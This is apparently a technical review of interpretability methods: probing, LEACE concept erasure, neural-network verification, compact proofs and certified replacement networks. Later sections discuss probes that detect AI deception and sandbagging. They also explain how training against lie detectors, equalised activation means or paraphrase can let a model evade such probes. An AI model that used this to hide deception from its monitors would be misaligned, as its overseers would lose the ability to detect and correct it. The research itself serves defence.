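Deleting any part of an activation can hurt the network's performance, so one control compares the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. A second control checks whether the procedure removed anything besides the property. It gives the network the property's true labels, retrains the layers after the edit and measures how much performance returns.

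They applied the test to BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT predicted the right word. With intact activations, it was right about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion (%) | Word accuracy, property deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
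| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

Deleting information about where phrases start did no harm, although a probe identifies these starts far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time. Across these five properties and a sixth, where phrases end, probe accuracy barely correlated with a property's importance in this test. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which an edit to the final layer cannot reveal.

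The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 of them leaves little information of any kind, and random deletion was almost as harmful. Restoring the true labels brought accuracy back only to 74%, so the procedure had also removed other features.

These figures are for words that BERT could see in its input. When a mask hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57% before any deletion. It fell to 4.7% whether the researchers deleted the grammatical relations or random directions. By the researchers' criterion, the experiment with masked words gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

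### The smallest edit that defeats every linear predictor

Deleting hundreds of directions turns out to be unnecessary. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that the following two statements are equivalent:

- Every class has the same mean activation.
- For every loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor does better than the best constant prediction.

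Linear probes can therefore extract no usable information about a label exactly when the class means coincide. One direction follows from the convexity of the loss. Averaged over a class, a convex loss is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, which for a linear predictor is its prediction at the class mean. If all the means are equal, the predictor's loss is therefore at least that of a constant predictor that always outputs its prediction for the shared mean.

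Conversely, suppose the best constant prediction is optimal for cross-entropy. Then the slope of the loss with respect to every weight must be zero when the weights are zero. Writing out these slopes shows that they are all zero only if the class means agree.

Equal means are also equivalent to zero covariance between the label and each entry of the activation. For a label with two values, let c be the vector of these covariances, Σ the covariance matrix of the activation and μ its mean. If Σ is invertible, the LEACE edit is

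r(x) = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The fraction is a single number, so the edit moves each activation along one direction, c. Among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant vector, this one equalises the class means with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

Take four equally likely activations, two from each class:

| Class | Before the edit | After the edit |
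|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Before the edit, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so a linear probe can separate the classes using the first entry. The entries' covariances with the label are c = (1, 0). Their variances are 6.5 and 2.5, and their covariance with each other is 2.5. Putting these values into the formula gives r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₂), and both class means become (0, 0).

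LEACE moves every point by 2, so the average squared change is 4. Setting the first entry to zero would also equalise the means, but with an average squared change of 6.5. LEACE changes the points less because it keeps the part of the first entry that can be predicted from the second. It still removes the rest of the first entry, along with any other property stored there.

### How a gentler edit changes the conclusions

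Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 parts of speech. The older method deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than guessing the most common label. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions. With the older method, editing layer 6 did the most damage to word prediction. LEACE edits had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, so anyone using only the older method would have picked out the wrong part of the network.

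LEACE does so little damage that it can be applied to every layer of a language model in turn. Using it to erase part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. A cruder method, which also equalises the class means, raised the loss to 3.24 bits per byte, so relying on it would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

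LEACE may also exaggerate how much a network uses the information it removes. In Pythia 12B, another language model, it raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, while predicting each token from its overall frequency gives a loss of only 2.66. Losing a source of information shouldn't make a good predictor worse than one that ignores context. At least part of the increase must therefore come from giving the later layers activations unlike those in training.

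### What a non-linear predictor can recover

In the four-point example, the first entry after the edit is 2 or −2 for class 1, and 1 or −1 for class 0. If u is that entry, then

ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − 1

is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0. A feed-forward step with two hidden units can therefore recover the label perfectly. If a network's behaviour survives a linear erasure, the network may be using the property in a form that the edit left intact.

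Even a linear rule can keep some predictive power after erasure, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy isn't a convex loss. Predicting class 1 whenever u exceeds 1.5 classifies three of the four points correctly, although a linear probe trained with cross-entropy would learn nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks examples, and therefore tests erased activations with non-linear predictors.

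In the extreme case of parity, LEACE would change nothing, because the mean activation for four random bits is (½, ½, ½, ½) for both odd and even strings. If we know how the parity is encoded, we can stop every predictor from recovering it by deleting any one bit.

We usually don't know how a trained network encodes a property. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information an edit can keep while removing a property completely, and constructs such an edit. The guarantee requires that the activations take finitely many values and that their distribution is known, but this distribution can be hard to estimate from limited data.

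Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a property from all non-linear predictors while preserving the other information in the activations, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. They argue that erasing a property is probably at least as hard as finding it, and that an activation could in principle hold it in encrypted form.

### Probes as detectors

A probe can be useful as an alarm even if the network never uses the information the probe detects. The activations only need to differ reliably between the cases that should trigger the alarm and those that shouldn't. Running the probe also takes little computation, because the model has already computed the activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that McKenzie and colleagues built a probe for high-stakes conversations that rivalled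 fine-tuned language models while using up to a million times less computation.

The same paper describes the best-known test of probes for deception, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested them on situations unlike the training data. These included the model concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, was the best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text. The probes differed less at the harder task of telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

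Companies have begun to deploy such probes. The acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credit a Google team with adding them to the public versions of Gemini.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and measured an AUROC of 0.979, which means the probe nearly always ranked a falsified case above an innocent one. But an alarm has to use a single threshold, and when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified cases. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

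If the last two rates held for whole conversations and one conversation in 10,000 were deceptive, a million conversations would produce about 19 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. The alarm could still help in choosing which conversations to check more closely, but it would not be enough to conclude that a particular one is deceptive.

It is also unclear what this probe detects. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a record of their actions. The probe must therefore have relied on signs of falsification in the record, not on direct access to Gemini's intentions.

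### What an accuracy figure promises on new inputs

If a probe catches all of 300 independent test cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of cases from the same source. A probe that missed more than 1% would catch all 300 less than 5% of the time. This bound applies only to the network and probe tested, and it does not cover cases from a different source.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that deception probes scored above 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks but lost much of their accuracy on shifted inputs. Training on text in a wider range of styles raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles the probes hadn't seen, for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The fragility therefore came from narrow training data rather than a basic limit of linear probes. Probes that work on new styles may still fail on new kinds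 of deception.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests that a single probe is unlikely to detect every kind of deception. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Choosing a single probe for all kinds of deception improved the average AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain is achievable when the kind of deception is known in advance, but someone guarding against unknown behaviour won't know this.

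### Training a model against its detector

Developers may also want to use a probe during training, penalising the model whenever the probe detects a lie. The model can lower the penalty by becoming honest or by lying in a way that the probe misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) finds that either can happen.

The LEACE theorem implies that a model can defeat every linear probe trained with a convex loss, including probes retrained later, just by giving honest and deceptive cases the same mean activation. Two ReLU units in the next layer may still distinguish the cases, as in the four-point example. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether training would produce such non-linear encodings. Defeating one fixed linear probe is even easier, because its output depends on only one of the layer's thousands of directions. The Alignment Project, a research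 fund backed by governments and companies, lists as open problems how training against lie detectors weakens them and whether the detectors scale to more capable models.

One precaution is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model, as in the 2025 study of lie detectors. The copy processes the trained model's response, and the probe uses the copy's activations. Further training can't change how the copy represents a given text. On familiar data, the study's detection rate ranged from 35% with no false alarms to 99.8% with false alarms on 25% of honest responses. But the trained model still generates the text that the copy processes, and the researchers found that adversarial wording could fool the detector.

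## Proving bounds on the behaviour of a given network

A proof that no wording fools a detector has to cover every input in a stated set. Checking each input separately works for the four-bit parity network, but a network that accepts real numbers has infinitely many inputs. *Neural-network verification* therefore calculates with whole sets of inputs at once.

### Enclosing every reachable activation

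A verifier starts from a set of allowed inputs, such as all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 1%. It then calculates, for each layer in turn, a set guaranteed to contain every activation these inputs can produce. If every point in the final set meets the requirement on the network's output, the network meets that requirement for every allowed input.

The simplest verifiers track an interval for each unit. Suppose each input of the two-bit network from the start of the report can take any value from 0 to 1:

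- The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) does too.
- The value x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- The output y = h₁ − 2h₂ is therefore at least 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and at most 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but loose, because the output stays between 0 and 1. An output of −2 would require h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, but h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when both are 1. The intervals don't record that the two units depend on the same sum.

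Smaller input sets give tighter bounds. If x₁ is between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.1, the same method proves that the output is between 0.7 and 1.1, so it rounds to 1 for every input in the set.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose the output feeds both inputs of an identical network, whose output feeds another, and so on. The true output of every network in the chain stays between 0 and 1, but the calculated interval widens to [−6, 4] after two networks and [−2,046, 1,024] after ten.

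More precise verifiers keep track of shared dependence. A *zonotope* describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = ½ + ½a and x₂ = ½ + ½b. The sum is never negative, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged and h₁ = 1 + ½a + ½b. The input to the second ReLU, z = ½a + ½b, can have either sign. The verifier encloses ReLU(z) between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + ½, and adds a variable c to cover the gap:

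h₂ = ¼ + ¼a + ¼b + ¼c

In y = h₁ − 2h₂, the terms in a and b cancel, which leaves ½ − ½c. The output therefore lies between 0 and 1, which is its exact range. In general, each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative makes the bounds somewhat looser, and this looseness accumulates over layers.

A verifier can also remove the slack by treating the two signs as separate cases. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, then y = x₁ + x₂, and otherwise y = 2 − (x₁ + x₂). The network is linear within each case, so standard methods find the exact range. But k units of uncertain sign produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

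### Why exact answers are hard

There is probably no general way to avoid this growth, because exact verification of ReLU networks is *NP-hard*, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017. *NP* is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. One reason verification is NP-hard is that ReLU units can imitate logic gates, so a network can check whether its input satisfies a given logical formula. Deciding whether any input makes that network output 1 then amounts to deciding whether the formula has a solution.

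The search for an input that violates a linear requirement is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete. A list of which units are on is enough to check a solution, because the network is linear once that list is fixed. Unless P = NP, no verifier can be exact and run in polynomial time on every network. Verifiers for larger networks are therefore usually *sound but incomplete*, which means that whatever they prove is true, but they fail to prove some true statements.

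An explanation of the network might make bounds on its behaviour easier to prove, but finding one can be as hard as proving the bounds directly. In interpretability research, a *circuit* is a part of a network that does a particular job, rather than an arrangement of logic gates. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, ask whether a fully connected ReLU network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network. Deciding this is NP-hard, whether the outputs must match on one input or on every input.

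One of their proofs starts from the problem of finding k people in a group who all know each other. It builds a four-layer network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units (eight when k = 3) exactly when k such people exist.

Looking only for small circuits doesn't make the search tractable. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten units from a thousand, and Adolfi and colleagues show that, under a widely believed conjecture, no algorithm can confine the rapid growth in running time to a factor that depends only on the circuit's size. They also prove that finding approximately minimal circuits is intractable.

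These results cover the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode hard problems. Trained networks may be easier to analyse, but that claim requires evidence for the networks in question.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues obtained such evidence for their small transformers, which output the largest of four numbers. Each has one layer with a single attention head, vectors of 32 numbers and no feed-forward step. They examined the weights of one network, found a simple algorithm, and confirmed that all 151 networks, trained from different random seeds, used it.

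The last position attends most strongly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight, before normalisation, by about 3.4. If the largest number is 63 and the other three are 62, the 63 receives about 53% of the attention, but if the others are all 58, it receives more than 99%. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the effect of position on attention barely changed average accuracy.

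To turn the explanation into a proof, they first prove a theorem that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the true accuracy. They then run the calculation on the given network, and measure the proof's length by the number of operations this takes. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the calculation assumes the worst value that part could take. Unlike the compression bounds on test error, the resulting bound holds with certainty and requires no sample of data, because the accuracy it bounds is an average over all possible sequences.

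The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy relies on attention being a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 30, 50, 7, for example, the numbers 12 and 30 both draw some attention away from 50, but a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse one alone. If the network is right on the related sequences that contain only 50, 7 and one of these two numbers, it must also be right on the original. So the proof only needs to consider sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, compared with 16.8 million full sequences. The calculation also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers and reuses intermediate results.

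Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they bound parts of the calculation separately and add the results. The resulting bound can be very loose. For example, if y and z are each 0 or 1, the minimum of 10y + (z − 10y) is 0. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 and −10, which add up to −10, because the first minimum uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 1.

The researchers reduce this loss by moving the average effect of y from the second term to the first. The average of z − 10y over z is ½ − 10y. Adding this to 10y leaves ½, and the rest of the second term, z − ½, is at least −½. The bound is now 0, the correct value. In the transformer proofs, this trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. It works because the researchers can tell from the explanation which quantities hardly vary.

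### Trading length for tightness

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: checking every input, the 95.3% proof, and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. They also tested the approach on another 604 networks trained on sequences of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees.

One measure of how much understanding a proof uses is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions about the network's structure. This number is about a billion for checking every input, 16,000 for the 95.3% proof and 8,000 for the 70.2% proof. Proofs that left fewer parameters unexplained tended to be shorter.

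The guarantees also depended on how well the explanation fit the network. Some of the short proofs assume that the attention score depends only on the size of the number attended to. In the trained networks, the component of the score that depends on size is about 620 times as large as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks with a higher ratio. The trend was clearest for one group of strategies, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

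The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no apparent structure. The matrix of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Approximating the finished product by its largest component gives a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but a proof must then allow for the worst way the errors could combine. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy guarantee became trivial. The errors don't combine this badly, but the researchers could show this only by multiplying the matrices in full.

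They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem, which would probably get worse with more layers. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, as mechanistic estimation does.

Later work applied compact proofs to other small networks. Adding two numbers with a fixed modulus is a standard test case. Researchers had described the algorithm that networks learn for this task, but not how the feed-forward layer carries out its part. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives an explanation and a formal proof. The layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of rectangles (numerical integration), and each hidden unit supplies one rectangle. This extends the method to feed-forward layers, which the max-of-four networks lacked.

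*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine two elements of a group, for example by merging two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Earlier papers had claimed to understand these networks but had missed much of their internal structure. The paper's new explanation led to accuracy bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the explanation, so attempting the proof also showed where the explanation was wrong.

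*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, because a good explanation should allow a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. A failed proof is harder to interpret, since it may mean that the explanation is wrong or only that nobody has found an efficient way to use it.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

In compact proofs, people find the explanation and then write a proof strategy around it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to automate the search for a circuit. They start with the whole network and try to remove one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. They offer three kinds of guarantee:

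- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a stated distance of the network's output for every input in small regions around some chosen examples. The parts outside the circuit are set to fixed values, such as zero.
- **Patching robustness:** on the chosen examples, the outputs stay close even if the parts outside the circuit take any values that they could have on inputs from a stated region.
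- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary parts, in one of several senses.

To check the first two, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one network that produces both outputs. An ordinary verifier can then bound the difference between the outputs.

They tested the method on four small vision networks. The parts are individual neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and filters in the other three, where each filter detects one pattern across the whole image. The table compares circuits found by testing only the chosen images with circuits found using the verifier. A circuit counts as robust if the verifier confirms input robustness over the whole region.

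| Task | Parts in the network | Circuit size, tested / verified | Tested circuits that are robust (%) | Time for a verified circuit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5 | 3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2 | 10 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6 | 17 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5 | 50 |

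The verified circuits are all robust by construction and only slightly larger than the circuits found by testing, most of which fail somewhere in the region. Testing took less than a second per circuit. The results for patching were similar. When the researchers set the parts outside the circuit to zero or to their average values during the search, 33% to 63% of the resulting circuits were robust to other possible values.

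However, the regions are very small. For handwritten digits, each input value could change by at most 0.01. Allowing changes of up to 0.05 increased the verified circuits to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. For the runway network, doubling the limit from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters. The circuits verified over these larger regions explain very little because they contain nearly the whole network.

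### What makes a circuit minimal

The simplest search removes one part at a time and can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs the parity of six internal bits. One bit equals the input x₂, two equal the input x₁, two equal the parity of x₁ and x₂, and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

A circuit made of the x₂ bit and the two copies of x₁ also outputs x₂. Removing any one of its three bits gives a wrong result, so the search would stop. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single bit. Another circuit has one copy of x₁ and one bit for the parity of x₁ and x₂. No bit or group of bits can be removed from it, but it is still twice as large as the smallest circuit.

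The search avoids the first problem if adding parts to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when the verifier checks input and patching robustness together, under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and values that different parts take on different inputs must be able to occur together on a single input.

The second condition is hard to satisfy, and even the two-bit network violates it. Its first hidden unit can be 0 and its second can be 1, but no input produces both values at once.

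To find the smallest circuit, the researchers look for small sets of parts whose removal breaks the network. When the property above holds, every correct circuit must contain at least one part from each such set, which gives a lower limit on its size. In some runs on handwritten digits, the simple search found a circuit whose size equalled this limit, which proves that no smaller one exists.

Verification limits the size of network the method can handle. The digit network has only 10,479 weights, and some checks still ran out of time. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve.

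### Replacement networks under paraphrase

Researchers who study language models often train a *replacement network*, a more readable network that stands in for part of the model, and interpret its features instead of the model's own units. It may be a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs an activation from a few features, or a *transcoder*, which uses a few features to reproduce the output of a feed-forward step. Researchers then read the labels of the active features as a description of what the model is doing. This is reasonable only if the replacement network is faithful, meaning it matches the model within a stated error.

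Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this for GPT-2 and four newer models with one to three billion parameters. They chose sentences with an ambiguous word and paraphrased the text before it by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. For each paraphrase, they recorded the activation at the ambiguous word. They then took the smallest box containing all these activations and searched it for points where the strongest features change.

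The overlap between two sets of 20 features is the number in both sets divided by the number in either. If ten features survive, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. With a single synonym, the search reduced the overlap in the worst layer to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. With full rephrasing, it fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. An overlap of 0.05 means about two of the 20 features survive.

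In one example, the input is a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at "culture" concern biology, which could alert someone monitoring the model. The researchers replaced "someone" with "somebody", searched the resulting box and found a point at which all four had dropped out of the top eight. The new sentence itself need not produce that activation, so the experiment shows that the features are fragile near the original activation, but not that this synonym hides them.

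### Certified error, layer by layer

Ladner and Althoff prove an upper bound on the largest error in any entry of the replacement network's output, over every point in the box. They use zonotopes to enclose the difference between the model's component and its replacement. The replacement's hidden layer is very wide, with 24,576 features for GPT-2, so they rearrange the calculation to avoid building a set of that size. The median check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. They also search for points with large errors, which gives a lower bound on the worst error.

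The certified error for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, about as much as paraphrasing changes the model's own activations. In later layers the certified error was much larger. The errors found by the search also increased with depth, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Transcoders generally had larger errors than sparse autoencoders in GPT-2. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median worst error was between 0.055 and 0.225 for a single synonym and between 0.19 and 1.9 for full rephrasing.

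They then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with an extra penalty on the size of the enclosed set of errors. This reduced the median certified error by about 90%. The autoencoder also used fewer features, an average of 13.9 per input instead of 74.4.

The reduction is less impressive in absolute terms, because the median certified error was still about 50 after retraining. The boxes had a median half-width of only 0.69, so the error the verifier allows is about 70 times as large as the variation caused by the paraphrases. The benefit also depended on box size. In a separate test, the researchers gave every box the same half-width.

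| Half-width of the box | Median certified error, original | Median certified error, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 |

Retraining nearly tripled the certified error for the smallest box. Making the box ten times as wide increased the original autoencoder's certified error by a factor of 29, so these bounds loosen quickly as the input set grows.

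The verifier can also show which features must stay among the 20 strongest. It calculates an interval for each feature's strength over the box, and a feature passes if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Only 2 to 3 of the original 20 features passed after retraining. Some of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since it predicted a different next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

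### The gap between layers

Ladner and Althoff built the box at each layer from sampled activations, because propagating a set of input sentences through the whole model would produce sets too loose to be useful. Each guarantee therefore covers only the activations in one box at one layer. It may not cover every paraphrase of the sentence, since a paraphrase outside the sample could produce an activation outside the box.

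The box also contains activations that no sentence produces. In the two-bit network, bit inputs produce only the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The smallest box around them includes (0, 1), where the output would be −2. A certified error has to allow for such points, which makes it larger than necessary.

Ladner and Althoff propose connecting the layers by verifying each block of the model separately and checking that every activation it can produce lies inside the next block's box. If this held from the input to the last layer, the guarantees would apply to all the synonym replacements covered by the first box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small. Enlarging them would loosen the bounds, so they also suggest running the verifier for longer or retraining parts of the model to make them more robust.

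Even with a complete chain of this kind, a replacement network can match the model closely and still have no feature for a dangerous concept, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge. Someone reading the replacement network's features would then miss that concept.
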